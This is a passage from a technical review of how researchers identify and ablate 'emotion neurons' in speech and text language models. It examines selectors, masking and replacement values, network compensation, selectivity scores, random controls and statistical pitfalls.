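Another experiment by Donnelly and Roegiest shows how a network's activity can follow something close to sentiment. Radford and colleagues describe the unit as a running estimate of local sentiment. When Donnelly and Roegiest added the word "Wonderful" to the end of every test sentence in the Stanford set, the accuracy of the classifier using all the units' final values fell from 91.76% to 52.17%. Adding "Terrible" instead reduced it to 72.16%. On the much longer IMDB reviews, one extra word hardly mattered,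 but ten reduced accuracy to about 50%. The final values gave too much weight to the last few words, which in ordinary reviews usually agree with the rest.

### Selectivity and importance in image networks

A unit in an image-recognition network is class-selective if it responds much more to one class of pictures, such as dogs, than to the others. *On the importance of single directions for generalization* (2018) compared the selectivity of units with their importance to the network's output and found that selectivity was a poor predictor of importance. In early layers the more selective units tended to matter less, and in later layers there was no relationship.

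*Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) describes conflicting evidence from one group, which found that removing units with a strong preference for lines at a particular angle did more damage than removing units with a weak preference. The paper suggests that reliance on removing one unit at a time could explain the conflict. If several units do the same job, removing any one of them may change nothing, so each looks unimportant even though the group is essential.

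These results only partly apply to emotion neurons, because overall accuracy can hide a large effect on one class. In a network with 100 equally common classes, removing a unit could make the network miss every dog and still lower overall accuracy by only one percentage point. The emotion studies therefore have reason to measure accuracy separately for each emotion. Still, a high selectivity score does not guarantee that a unit has a large effect on performance.

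A neuron may also take part in computations unrelated to emotion. Selectors compare its activity between emotions but do not measure what it does in other tasks, such as translation or arithmetic. Even in the emotion task, the August study counts activity only outside the instruction, while its silencing formula applies at every token position. A neuron on the anger list could therefore also help the model read the numbered options, and the firing probabilities would not show it. Neurons that are active nearly all the time are the extreme case, and removing them can harm recognition of every emotion alike.

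### Labeling neurons from activity alone

In *Lost in Activations*, a study of emotion in text, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) measured only neuron activity but interpreted it in terms of how the model uses the neurons. They studied XLM-R, a multilingual text model trained to sort English sentences into six categories (neutral, joy, love, anger, fear and sadness). They ran it on Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian sentences and recorded 768 neurons in its next-to-last layer. They called a neuron "polyglot" if its normalized activity for an emotion was above 0.5 in all four languages, and "monolingual" if it was high in only one.

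Singh and colleagues classed about 15% of the emotion-sensitive neurons as polyglot and 35% as monolingual, and the rest were only weakly active. Arabic had 111 monolingual neurons and Japanese 98, but Slovenian had only 13. Activity patterns across neurons were similar between languages, with a correlation of 0.94 between Dutch and Slovenian and 0.77 between Arabic and Dutch. They conclude that Slovenian relies strongly on representations shared across languages, while Japanese and Arabic rely more on language-specific neurons.

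To say that a model relies on a neuron is a claim about use, but the study measured only activity. The final classifier could give an Arabic neuron almost no weight, so that the neuron's strong response to Arabic would have almost no effect on the answer. The model was also not very accurate on these languages. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 0.35 for Arabic to 0.44 for Slovenian, where 1 is perfect. If the model often fails to recognize sadness, a neuron's high activity for sad sentences is no evidence that it helps to recognize sadness. The count of polyglot neurons also depends on the cutoff. A neuron with activity of 0.9 in three languages and 0.49 in the fourth would not be counted.

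The obvious test would be to silence the 111 Arabic neurons and see whether accuracy falls in Arabic but not in the other languages. Singh and colleagues recommend this kind of work, writing that ablation, or swapping activity between inputs, could determine whether polyglot neurons are necessary for predicting emotion. The August speech study cites Singh and colleagues' paper as evidence that emotion-correlated neurons found in one language fail to generalize to others, but that paper shows only that many of these neurons are not active in the same way across languages.

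### Why researchers still start with correlation

Neurons have to be ranked in some way before any are silenced, because testing the effect of every neuron directly would take far too long. If the model has about 352,000 neurons, like the text model of similar size, silencing each in turn on the 1,000 test clips from IEMOCAP would take 352 million runs. At ten clips a second, that is more than a year for one model on one corpus. Recording activity takes one run per clip, and the same recordings can be used for every neuron and every emotion. Silencing neurons one at a time would also miss those that other neurons can replace, and there are far too many possible groups to test them all.

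Instead of ranking components by correlation, Banerjee and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each one affects the answer, which takes less compute than removing them one by one. These estimates come closer than firing counts to measuring whether the model uses a component, although the researchers warn that they can put components in the wrong order. To check the estimates, they kept only the top 20% of components by estimated effect, and these reproduced the full model's behavior.

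Correlation is necessary in one sense, because a neuron whose contribution was exactly the same for every recording could not help the model tell angry speech from sad speech, however important it was for other reasons. But that contribution includes v and the timing of the activity, whereas the selectors measure only how often the gate is above zero. A neuron that fails the filter may therefore still carry information about emotion.

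Selective firing has proved useful as a filter. In the January study, Zhao and colleagues found that silencing MAD and ConAct neurons had emotion-specific effects, while silencing the same number of random neurons did very little. Researchers could improve the filter without any interventions by also running the selector on recordings of fixed sentences and keeping the neurons that score well on both kinds of speech. This would remove many of the neurons that respond only to words, before the slower experiments begin.

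## Deactivating neurons and what a loss shows

Once a selector has produced a list of anger neurons, researchers can switch those neurons off and run the model on the test clips again. If the model then labels fewer angry clips correctly, it may use those neurons to recognize anger, but the loss can have other causes. Researchers can also sometimes switch off neurons that the model does use without causing any loss.

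### The mask

Zhao and colleagues deactivate neurons with a mask r, which has one entry for each coordinate of the gate vector g:

r = 0 for each neuron on the emotion's list, and 1 for every other neuron

new g = g × r

Each decoder layer has its own mask. The model multiplies the altered gate by v and then continues as normal. At the usual selection rate, the masks for a model the size of LLaMA-2 7B contain about 1,760 zeros in total.

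The same mask silences the neurons at every token position, both while the model processes the sound, the instruction and the numbered options and when it produces its answer. A loss could arise at any of these stages. Masking only the sound positions in one run and only the answer position in another would help locate it.

Zhao and colleagues drew their random control neurons from all layers and averaged the results over five draws. They did not match the random neurons to the listed ones layer by layer, but in pilot checks, matching them gave similar results. The control tests whether losing any 0.5% of the neurons would do the same damage. But the random neurons are not matched to the listed ones for activity, and zeroing a gate that is already near zero removes almost nothing. A stricter control would use neurons that fire as often as the listed ones but equally often for every emotion.

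### What zero means for a gated neuron

Setting a neuron's gate g to zero removes its whole term, g × v × w, where w is the neuron's column of W. The effect of removing it therefore also depends on v and w, although researchers choose the neuron by g alone.

Suppose a neuron's gate averages 2 on angry clips and close to 0 on all others, and suppose adding w raises the model's score for anger in later layers. If v is 1.5 on angry clips, the neuron adds 3w, and deactivating it lowers that score. If v is −1.5, the neuron adds −3w, so deactivating it raises the score and would raise recall for anger. Every selector that counts open gates would rank the two neurons equally. The negative case is probably common, since v was negative in about half of the largest contributions in Gemma 3 4B.

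In the speech experiments, w can hardly represent the answer "anger" directly, because Zhao and colleagues shuffle the numbered options for every clip. The neuron has to change something about the represented emotion, which later layers convert into the right number. The effect of silencing a neuron on the answer therefore depends on those layers.

A closed gate can also be slightly negative, since SiLU falls to about −0.28 when u is −1.28. Zeroing the gate then removes a small push opposite to the one the neuron would give with an open gate and the same v. Kong and colleagues' grammar tests suggest that such pushes can matter.

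### Choosing a replacement value

Zero is the simplest replacement for a neuron's activation, but it may not be neutral for the network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) calls zero arbitrary for this reason and repeats its zeroing experiments with mean values. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to replacing a model's internal activity, describes the mean as slightly more principled.

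The main alternatives are easiest to compare on one neuron, such as neuron C from the earlier example. Its gate is open at 40% of positions in angry clips, 10% in happy clips and 5% in neutral and sad clips. We assume that the gate's value is 3 when open and 0 when closed, and that each emotion has the same number of positions.

| Method | Value given to the gate of neuron C |
|---|---|
| Zero | 0 |
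| Mean over all clips | 0.45 |
| Resampling from another clip | 3 about 15% of the time, otherwise 0 |
| Peak (most common value) | 0 |
| Optimal constant | whichever value disturbs the model's answers least |

The peak method, from *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), is based on the observation that a neuron's values often cluster around one prominent peak.

Neuron C's gate is zero 85% of the time and never takes its mean value. Neuron A's gate is open at about 90% of positions whatever the emotion, so zero is rare for it, and its mean, 2.7, is close to its usual value. Zeroing is therefore a mild change for a seldom-active neuron but a severe one for a neuron that is nearly always active. This may explain why, in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, zeroing units in image networks did significantly less damage than setting them to their means,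 although the mean is supposed to be the less disruptive choice.

Setting a neuron to zero also tests something different from setting it to its mean. According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), replacing activity with a mean or with a value from another input deletes the information that varies across inputs and preserves what is constant. If a neuron helps the model follow the instruction equally well on every clip, setting it to its mean over clips of all emotions would leave much of that help in place, while setting it to zero would remove it. The mean is therefore the more relevant test for a claim about emotion. It must cover all the emotions, because a mean over angry clips alone would hold the neuron at its typical level for anger, which might hardly affect the model on angry clips.

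For a gated neuron, setting g to zero makes the whole term zero, but setting g to 0.45 leaves 0.45 × v × w, which still varies from clip to clip because v does. To remove all of the neuron's information about the clip by using a mean, researchers would have to replace the product g × v with its mean.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways in which a replacement value can do harm. Deletion removes the information the component carried about the input. Spoofing inserts false information, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or put it into a state that no training input produced. Only the harm from deletion measures what the component contributed. Giving an anger neuron the value it had on a happy clip removes evidence of anger (deletion) and may add evidence of happiness (spoofing).

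Their remedy is to search by gradient descent for the constant a that minimizes the average gap between the altered and original models' outputs. On average, this constant does no more harm than zero or the mean, which are also constants. It also does no more harm than resampling, because the average harm over many randomly drawn values cannot be smaller than the harm from the best single value. None of these values depends on the input, so any harm beyond that of the best constant must come from spoofing.

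Li and Janson tested the methods on GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the optimal constant did 11.1% as much harm as zeroing, 33.0% as much as the mean and 17.7% as much as resampling. By this measure, spoofing accounted for nearly nine-tenths of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing. The components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks, so the proportion could be quite different for single neurons, particularly those that are usually off.

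To find the optimal constant to replace the anger neurons' activations, researchers would have to use clips of every emotion. If they used only angry clips, they could end up with a value that signals anger, and the model would still answer correctly without any information from those neurons.

Even when zero is a common value for each neuron, it may be unusual for all of them to be zero at once. In normal angry speech, some of the 1,760 anger neurons are probably active at almost every position. The mask sets all of them to zero at every position, so the later layers receive a combination of values that may never have occurred in training.

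### Necessity in two small circuits

Zhao and colleagues describe deactivation as a test of necessity. In ordinary language, a necessary part is one without which a thing cannot work at all, but the experiments measure something weaker and more exact. For a set of neurons S and an emotion e:

loss(S, e) = recall for e in the intact model − recall for e with S replaced

A set of neurons S is necessary to the degree that deactivating it lowers recall more than deactivating comparable random sets does. This result applies only to the model, replacement value and clips tested. If recall for anger falls from 60% to 47%, the model still recognizes most of the angry clips it recognized before, and the set is necessary only for the 13-point difference. Recall also changes only when the model's top answer changes. If the probability of "anger" on a clip drops from 0.9 to 0.6, "anger" is still the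 top answer, so the clip doesn't add to the loss.

Two hypothetical circuits show how this measure can mislead. In the first, neurons a and b are both active on every angry clip and no others, and the model answers "anger" if at least one of them is active. In the second, neuron s is active whenever the recording contains a voice, and the model multiplies the evidence for every emotion by the activation of s before using it to answer. If no evidence remains, the model answers "neutral". Both circuits are perfectly accurate when intact.

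| Recall (%) after removing | Anger | Happiness | Neutral | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| b | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| a and b | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| s | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

Suppose a model recognizes anger using only two neurons, a and b, and either one is enough. Removing just one of them then changes nothing. Ablating a set of neurons can be misleading for the same reason. If a selector ranks a just inside the top 0.5% and b just outside, silencing the top 0.5% causes no loss in anger recognition.

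Removing s eliminates recall for anger, just as removing a and b does, so the two cases look identical on angry clips alone. But s has no more to do with anger than with happiness, and removing it also eliminates recall for the other emotions. The exception is neutral, which survives only because the model falls back on that answer.

A loss after deactivating a whole set of neurons also does not show that each neuron in the set matters, because 50 of the 1,760 could account for the entire loss.

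### How networks compensate

In the first circuit, b is active all along. A network can also contain components that become active only after another component is removed, and researchers could not find these by recording the intact model.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) describe in *The Hydra Effect* how later layers of a language model can partly compensate for the loss of an earlier one. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport an athlete plays. They replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed to the score of the model's original answer. In some cases a later attention layer contributed more than before. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the top answer, lowered it less. These responses were strongest at the middle layers,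 where they restored about 70% of the lost score.

To describe this, McGrath and colleagues distinguish a component's direct effect, which is the change in the output when everything else stays fixed, from its total effect, which includes the reactions of later layers. Recall after deactivation reflects the total effect. They also give two toy models in which the total effect of removing x is zero. In both, the output is y = x + f, where x normally equals an input u and f is the response of a later component:

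Erasure: f = −x, so y is always 0

Self-repair: f = 0 while x equals u, and f = u once x is removed, so y is always u

Removing x leaves the output unchanged under both erasure and self-repair. With erasure, x never influenced the output because a later component always cancelled it. With self-repair, x supplied the whole output until it was removed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested for self-repair in several models on ordinary text, removing only one attention head at a time. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the correct next word and its removal lowers that score by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. They found such repair for many heads in later layers. The repair was incomplete on average, and it varied so much that removing the same head could greatly worsen the model's prediction of one word and improve its prediction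 of another.

Part of the repair came from rescaling. Before computing its final scores, a model divides its final vector by a measure of the vector's size. Removing a component usually shrinks the vector, so the division enlarges whatever remains, including other evidence for the right answer. Rushing and Nanda very tentatively estimate that this accounts for around 30% of the repair. Zeroing changes the vector's size most, and for one head it sometimes raised the score of the correct word even though the head had been supporting that word. They therefore suggest avoiding zeroing.

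Individual neurons also compensated for removed attention heads. In Llama-7B, a single neuron in the last feed-forward block offset at least 10% of a removed head's effect in over 40% of the cases examined. In a smaller model, the neurons that compensated most varied from text to text, and none was among the top ten for more than 16% of the words. Researchers therefore cannot easily list the compensating neurons and silence them too.

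In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven language model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. One of the five was Qwen2, the predecessor of Qwen2.5, the family from which at least two of the three speech decoders started. In Llama 3.1 8B, the amount of correction rose and fell almost in proportion when they scaled the earlier layer's output up or down. When they removed that output, the next layer wrote something that pointed partly in the same direction as the missing output. They caution that such an extreme change puts the model into states it never reaches in normal use, and that the next layer's response to the removal may have a different cause from the correction.

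These experiments removed heads and whole layers. The emotion studies deactivate a small share of the neurons in many layers at once, and how strongly a model compensates for that is unknown. Compensation makes the performance loss smaller than the neurons' contribution, and spoofing makes it larger. A 13-point fall in recall therefore does not mean that the neurons contributed 13 points, and the model may have been using them even if recall does not fall.

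### Silencing emotion neurons in text models

Researchers had tried to deactivate emotion neurons in text models before the speech studies, with mixed results. In *Do Large Language Models Have "Emotion Neurons"?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons tied to six basic emotions and masked them in different proportions and ranges of layers. Accuracy depended on both choices, and they concluded that models process emotion in a multilayered and complex way. Zhao and colleagues cite this result as validation by deactivation, whereas Wang, Zhang and colleagues call the changes inconsistent or trivial and a sign of redundancy.

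Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, studied how a text model expresses emotion. They gave Llama-3.2-3B short descriptions of everyday events, with an instruction such as "Always reply in anger", and computed for each layer a direction d that distinguished one emotion from the others. They then scored each neuron by

contribution = (g × v) × (w · d)

where w · d measures how far the neuron's push points along the emotion's direction. Because this score includes v and w, a neuron that is very active but pushes away from anger gets a negative score, which avoids the problem with counting open gates.

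They zeroed the product g × v for the top-ranked neurons, only at the last token of the prompt. Silencing two neurons in each of the 28 layers (56 in all) sharply reduced the strength of the emotion in the model's activity, and silencing four per layer reduced it further. Silencing more, up to 128 per layer, made almost no further difference. Silencing random sets of the same sizes had almost no effect, averaged over ten draws.

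Wang and colleagues infer that a few neurons dominate. But they measured the size of the model's activity along the same directions d they had used to rank the neurons, and removing the largest contributors to a quantity will generally reduce it unless later layers make up the difference. They ran the test on new event descriptions, which guards against a fluke of the first set. The test shows that the neurons build this internal signal, but not how many replies would have stopped sounding angry or whether the same neurons help a model recognize anger in someone else.

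Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the strangest results, in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*. They zeroed the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy in Llama-3.1-8B while the model classified emotions in written dialogue, and accuracy rose for five of the six emotions. When they replaced each selected neuron's activity with the average of the unselected neurons in its layer, rather than with the neuron's own mean, accuracy rose for four.

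| Change in accuracy (points) | Happiness | Sadness | Anger | Fear | Surprise | Disgust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | +5.46 | +4.32 | +7.92 | +1.22 | −2.85 | +3.47 |
| Average of other neurons | +6.79 | −1.13 | +5.84 | +5.37 | −3.59 | +5.62 |
| Adaptive masking | −9.25 | −8.63 | −10.14 | −7.85 | −11.42 | −14.26 |

Zheng and colleagues suspect that other pathways took over from the silenced neurons. That would explain why accuracy did not fall, but it does not readily explain an eight-point gain. The neurons may have been steering the model away from the right answer. They may also have had little to do with emotion, because the published formula takes the entropy of the raw firing probabilities without rescaling them to sum to one. The formula gives a score of 0.06 to a neuron active at 99% of positions for all six emotions, 0.04 to one active at 0.1% for all six, and 1.12 to one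 active at 40% for anger and 5% for each of the others. Choosing the lowest scores would therefore favor neurons that are nearly always on or nearly always off.

The third row of the table gives the results of adaptive masking, the method they devised in response. It starts from different neurons, the 10% whose average activity differs most between the target emotion and the others. It scales them down without switching them off, reducing the more active ones further. If accuracy on a development set has not fallen, it tightens the selection and strengthens the reduction. They then report the effect on separate test data.

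The losses carried over to the test data and to other datasets, so they are not artifacts of tuning. But a procedure that increases the damage until accuracy falls is not a fair test of whether those neurons matter. Zheng and colleagues report neither a comparison with random neurons put through the same procedure nor the effect of each mask on the other emotions. Interfering with a tenth of the neurons, twenty times the usual fraction in the speech studies, might well lower accuracy on almost anything. The change from gains to losses probably comes at least as much from the new choice of neurons as from the gentler masking.

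### Erasing a concept from a speech encoder

A set of neurons can be necessary for some of a model's recall on an emotion without containing all of the model's information about that emotion. Removing all of that information generally takes a much larger intervention.

In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on two speech encoders, Whisper and HuBERT. A sparse autoencoder re-expresses a model's activity as a combination of a few features drawn from a large learned set, here 6,144, in the hope that each feature will be easier to interpret than a neuron. The researchers ranked the features by how well they distinguished a given vowel or accent, deleted them in that order, and checked what a separate classifier could still recognize.

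For recordings of five speakers pronouncing letters, deleting the top 1,152 features (19%) almost entirely erased the vowel "A". Recognition of the other vowels stayed good until more than 27% of the features were deleted. The study's summary that erasing a concept takes 19–27% of the features is based on these results for one vowel. Accent was harder to remove, taking about 2,000 features, or roughly a third. According to the study, researchers working with text models have removed concepts such as gender or occupation by deleting only tens of features.

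Aparin and colleagues also used these features to classify emotions. For accent and emotion, their tasks with more than two classes, it took between 500 and 3,000 features to capture most of the relevant information.

Silencing 0.5% of the neurons in an audio-language model can lower its recall for an emotion by more than ten points. This is compatible with Aparin and colleagues' result, because they trained new classifiers on what remained, and those classifiers could learn to use whatever evidence was left. Donnelly and Roegiest's retrained classifiers likewise did almost as well without the sentiment unit. When neurons in an audio-language model are silenced, its later layers keep the same weights and so can't adapt. Training a probe on the model's activity while its anger neurons are silenced would show how much information about anger survives.

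## What a selective effect looks like

To tell a selective loss from general damage, researchers also measure how silencing the anger neurons affects recognition of happy, neutral and sad clips, and how silencing the neurons for those emotions affects recognition of angry clips.

### Self-effects and cross-effects

In the January study, Zhao and colleagues silence the neurons for one emotion at a time and measure recall for all five emotions each time, which gives a table of 25 changes. Let D(s, e) be the change in recall for emotion e, in percentage points, when the model runs without the neurons chosen for emotion s:

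D(s, e) = recall for e without the neurons for s − recall for e in the intact model

Then

self-effect(e) = D(e, e)

average cross-effect(e) = the average of D(s, e) over every emotion s other than e

self–cross gap(e) = self-effect(e) − average cross-effect(e)

Losses are negative, so the gap is more negative for more selective neurons. In the August study, Zhao and colleagues call the gap the Emotion Selectivity Score and average it over all emotions that have test clips.

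The invented table below has three emotions. Each row gives the changes in recall after silencing one set of neurons.

| Neurons silenced | Angry clips | Happy clips | Sad clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | −12 | +9 | −2 |
| Happiness | −6 | −10 | +1 |
| Sadness | +8 | −7 | −14 |

The self-effects lie on the diagonal and average −12. The cross-effects for anger are the other two numbers in the first column, −6 and +8, which average +1. Subtracting that average from anger's self-effect of −12 gives a gap of −13. The same calculation gives −11 for happiness and −13.5 for sadness, so the average gap is −12.5.

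The six cross-effects average 5.5 points in size but only +0.5 when their signs are included, because gains and losses nearly cancel. For example, silencing the anger neurons raised recall for happiness by 9 points, while silencing the sadness neurons lowered it by 7. A gain like this often means that answers have moved from one label to another. Reporting the average size alongside the signed average would reveal the cancellation. Sampling noise alone makes the average size larger than zero, so it would need to be compared with the same figure for random sets of neurons.

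### Reading down a column and along a row

The gap formula compares different neuron sets on the same clips, so it compares values within a column. Comparing values within a row shows how a single set affects different emotions. The argument's third premise, that silencing the anger neurons spares the other emotions, is a claim about a row.

Reading the results by row and by column can lead to different conclusions. Suppose sadness recognition is easily disrupted, so recall for sadness falls by 20 points whichever set of neurons the researchers silence, while recall for the other emotions never changes. The sadness neurons look perfectly selective along the sadness row, because silencing them lowers recall only for sad clips. But the sadness column shows that silencing any other set lowers sadness recall just as much, so the gap between the sadness neurons and the other sets is zero.

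Suppose silencing the anger neurons lowers the score for every emotion by 15 points, and silencing any other set has no effect. The anger neurons look selective in the anger column, with a gap of −15, but the anger row shows that silencing them impairs recognition of all emotions equally.

Averaged over all emotions, the gap is the same whether one reads columns or rows, because both readings use every off-diagonal number once. It is also zero in both of these examples. With three emotions, the average self-effect and the average cross-effect are both −6.7 for the fragile emotion and both −5 for the destructive set. The averaged gap is therefore less likely than the gap for a single emotion to suggest a selective effect where there is none. But it can still be well above zero when the neurons have no selective effect for one of the emotions.

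### Silencing emotion neurons in three models

The table gives Zhao and colleagues' January results at the usual selection rate of 0.5%. Each cell shows the self-effect and then the mean cross-effect, in percentage points, averaged over the three corpora. Random sets belong to no emotion, so they have one figure each.

| Selector | Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | Kimi-Audio | Audio Flamingo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
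| ConAct | −13.5 / +1.8 | −11.7 / +0.4 | −14.6 / +0.7 |
| MAD | −13.1 / +0.2 | −13.6 / −1.3 | −15.2 / −2.0 |
| LAPE | +1.0 / 0.0 | −0.8 / −0.9 | −6.5 / −1.9 |
| LAP | −7.6 / −7.3 | +0.3 / −0.6 | −34.6 / −35.3 |
| Random | +0.3 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

When neurons were chosen with ConAct or MAD, silencing an emotion's own neurons lowered recall for that emotion by 11.7 to 15.2 points, while silencing the neurons for other emotions changed it by 2 points or less on average. Silencing random sets of neurons had almost no effect. The losses were partial. With ConAct, average recall fell from about 46% to 33% for Qwen2.5-Omni, from 57% to 45% for Kimi-Audio and from 54% to 39% for Audio Flamingo 3, all still well above the 20% expected from guessing.

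The effect varied between corpora, most in Qwen2.5-Omni, where the ConAct self-effect was −19.6 on MELD and −7.4 on MSP-Podcast. In the other two models it stayed between −10.7 and −15.7. The gap was at least 7.8 points for both selectors in all nine combinations of model and corpus, so no single model or corpus accounts for the averages.

One row of the breakdown by corpus contains an error. Three of the cross-effects listed for Audio Flamingo 3 on IEMOCAP repeat Qwen2.5-Omni's figures for MSP-Podcast and do not match the gaps printed beneath them. Recalculating from the gaps gives cross-effects of −1.9 for MAD and +0.4 for ConAct, which agree with the averaged figures, so the error seems to be confined to the breakdown.

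MAD's cross-effects were lower than ConAct's in every model, by 1.6 to 2.7 points. This is expected, because a MAD list can include neurons like B in the earlier example, which mostly affect other emotions when silenced, and can share neurons with the lists for those emotions.

Silencing the neurons chosen by LAP does damage that isn't selective. In Audio Flamingo 3, silencing the LAP neurons for an emotion lowered the score on that emotion by 34.6 points, but silencing the LAP neurons for other emotions lowered it by 35.3. Judged by self-effects alone, LAP would seem to have found the most important emotion neurons. Average recall fell to about 19%, close to guessing, and to 13% on MELD. Always choosing the same option would score about 20%, because the options are in random order, so some of the answers on MELD were probably unusable. Zhao and colleagues count an answer that names no option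 as invalid.

A language model can depend heavily on a few neurons for almost everything it does. *Tiny Brains, Giant Impact* (2026) calls these "keystone" neurons. Silencing them made the model collapse completely, while silencing the neurons with the largest weights degraded it less, and silencing random neurons of the same kind did only limited damage. LAP favors neurons that are active nearly all the time, so its lists for Audio Flamingo 3 may include some keystone neurons. Any that LAP selected in Kimi-Audio had little influence, since silencing the LAP neurons there changed recall by less than a point.

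Zhao and colleagues also varied the selection rate for a fixed model and selector. Ablating even a small set of neurons reduced recall, mainly for the targeted emotion. Larger sets increased those losses but also changed recall for other emotions more, which the researchers interpreted as growing disruption of processing that the emotions share. The ranking probably contributes too, because neurons lower on the list have smaller margins between emotions. If they chose the 0.5% rate using the same test clips as the main results, the reported gaps are slightly too large, though hardly by ten points.

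### What the random sets rule out

The random sets show that removing 0.5% of the neurons does not by itself lower the model's score by 12 points. But with only five random sets, this control is weaker than it looks. A chosen set that was no different from a random one would still have a one in six chance of doing more damage than all five.

The effect of silencing random sets of neurons can also vary widely. In *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026), silencing random sets in a language model usually did little, but a few sets happened to include neurons that the model depended on, and the spread of effects kept growing with more draws. By the end of training, the chosen neurons did more damage than every one of 320 random sets of the same size for only 8 of 16 concepts.

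This kind of luck is unlikely to explain the January results. If one of the five random sets had caused a 13-point drop, the average would have fallen by 2.6 points unless other sets offset it. The random average never fell by more than 0.62 points in any of the nine combinations of model and corpus. Five draws could still have missed a rare, very damaging set, but for luck to explain the results, the ConAct and MAD sets chosen for an emotion would have to do that much damage repeatedly, and only to that emotion.

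Because the random neurons came from all layers equally, few of them were in the first layer, where many of the chosen neurons are. This could matter if the first layer is especially sensitive. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) reports an experiment that removed six whole layers at random from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text. One draw included the first layer and gave a perplexity of 204,370, while the draws that kept that layer averaged 350. Silencing a few dozen neurons is far milder than removing a layer, but a control with few neurons in a sensitive layer will still understate the damage that any set in that layer would do. The pilot checks with layer-matched neurons make this less of a worry, although Zhao and colleagues give no figures for them.

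The lack of matching for activity is harder to dismiss. Silencing neuron C from the earlier example removes four times as many open gates on angry clips as on happy ones. If removing activity harms the model regardless of what the neurons do, silencing the anger neurons would do the most harm on angry clips, and silencing the happiness neurons would do the most harm on happy clips. This would produce a diagonal pattern even if none of the neurons were involved in recognizing emotion.

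The LAP results count against this explanation in Kimi-Audio. Its LAP neurons are the most active in the model, so silencing them removes far more activity than silencing the ConAct neurons does, yet recall hardly changed. In Audio Flamingo 3, silencing the LAP neurons did severe damage, so the explanation remains possible there.

Random neurons matched for activity would test this directly, and researchers have run similar controls on other models. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) compares 26 features of Llama-3.3-70B's activity that were linked to self-correction with three random sets of 26, matched for how often and how strongly they were active. The model corrected itself much less when the linked features were removed, but removing the matched features did not have this effect.

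Close matches are not always available. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (2026) paired each chosen feature in a multimodal model with the nearest available one in firing rate and average activity. For two of the brain networks studied, the chosen features still had 1.6 to 7 times as much activity as their matches, and the main comparison left those networks out. Strongly selective emotion neurons could cause the same difficulty, since few neurons may be very active on angry clips and equally active on others.

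### Sampling error

The main table of the January study has no confidence intervals. In the August study, Zhao and colleagues explain that they don't compute intervals from repeated runs because every run gives the same result. But recall would still vary with the sample of test clips. They acknowledge that resampling the clips would measure this variation, and report the spread between languages instead.

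A rough calculation shows that the 12-to-15-point gaps in the January results are far too large to be noise. The MELD test set has 1,000 clips. Suppose that silencing each emotion's own neurons makes the model misclassify 185 clips it had right and correctly classify 50 it had wrong. The self-effect is then −13.5 points, with a standard error of about 1.5. Clips from the same speaker are not independent, so the true standard error is larger, but not large enough to explain gaps of this size.

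Each pairing of an emotion with a neuron set is tested on only 200 clips. If an intervention turns 12 correct answers wrong and 20 wrong answers correct, accuracy rises by 4 points with a standard error of 2.8. Individual cross-effects of this size could easily be noise, and so could the differences of a point or two between MAD and ConAct in any one model. The difference between MAD and ConAct is more believable because it had the same direction in all three models.

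Comparing chosen and random sets of neurons on the same examples makes the test more sensitive, because some examples are hard whichever neurons the researchers silence. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) makes this comparison for neurons tied to particular languages, using paired t-tests on 100 examples. The emotion studies already have the recordings needed for such a test.

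### Emotions that cannot fall further

Silencing neurons can't lower recall below zero. MiniCPM-o-4.5 recognized only 0.8% of fearful clips, so no set of neurons could have a self-effect on fear below −0.8 points, and a gap near zero wouldn't show whether the model has fear neurons. Zhao and colleagues advise caution about this result and suggest that the same limit partly explains why effects are weaker for fear than for anger, happiness and sadness across the models. Qwen2.5-Omni's average recall for fear is 7.2%, which leaves only slightly more room for a drop.

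An emotion that the model recognizes poorly weakens the averaged score. If four emotions have a gap of −10 and fear can reach only −1, the average is −8.2, which understates the selectivity for the other four.

A floor also distorts the cross-effects. Silencing the anger neurons in MiniCPM-o-4.5 could lower its fear score by at most 0.8 points, even if it destroyed the model's ability to recognize fear, so fear would look unharmed in the table. Adding emotions that the model barely recognizes therefore makes any neuron set look more selective, as long as its target emotion is not one of them.

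One remedy for low starting recall is to measure the probability that the model gives to the correct answer, which can drop even on a fearful clip that the model already gets wrong. Another is to report the loss as a share of the starting recall. A loss of 13 points is then a fifth of a 65% recall and half of a 26% recall. Neither remedy helps much if the model could barely recognize the emotion to begin with.

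### Tasks other than emotion

The January study tests the model only on naming emotions. A neuron could appear to be an anger neuron in these tests even if its function isn't specific to emotion. For example, it might help the model recognize shouted words, which are more common in angry clips. Silencing it would then make the model misrecognize angry speakers' words, and because these models rely heavily on words, recall for anger would fall while recall for other emotions stayed the same.

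A transcription test can show whether removing a model's anger neurons damages more than its emotion recognition. If the model transcribes angry clips as accurately as before, it doesn't need those neurons to recognize the words. If it makes more mistakes on angry clips, its lower recall for anger may simply result from trouble processing angry speech. Testing whether the model can still identify the speaker's gender or answer ordinary text questions would detect broader damage.

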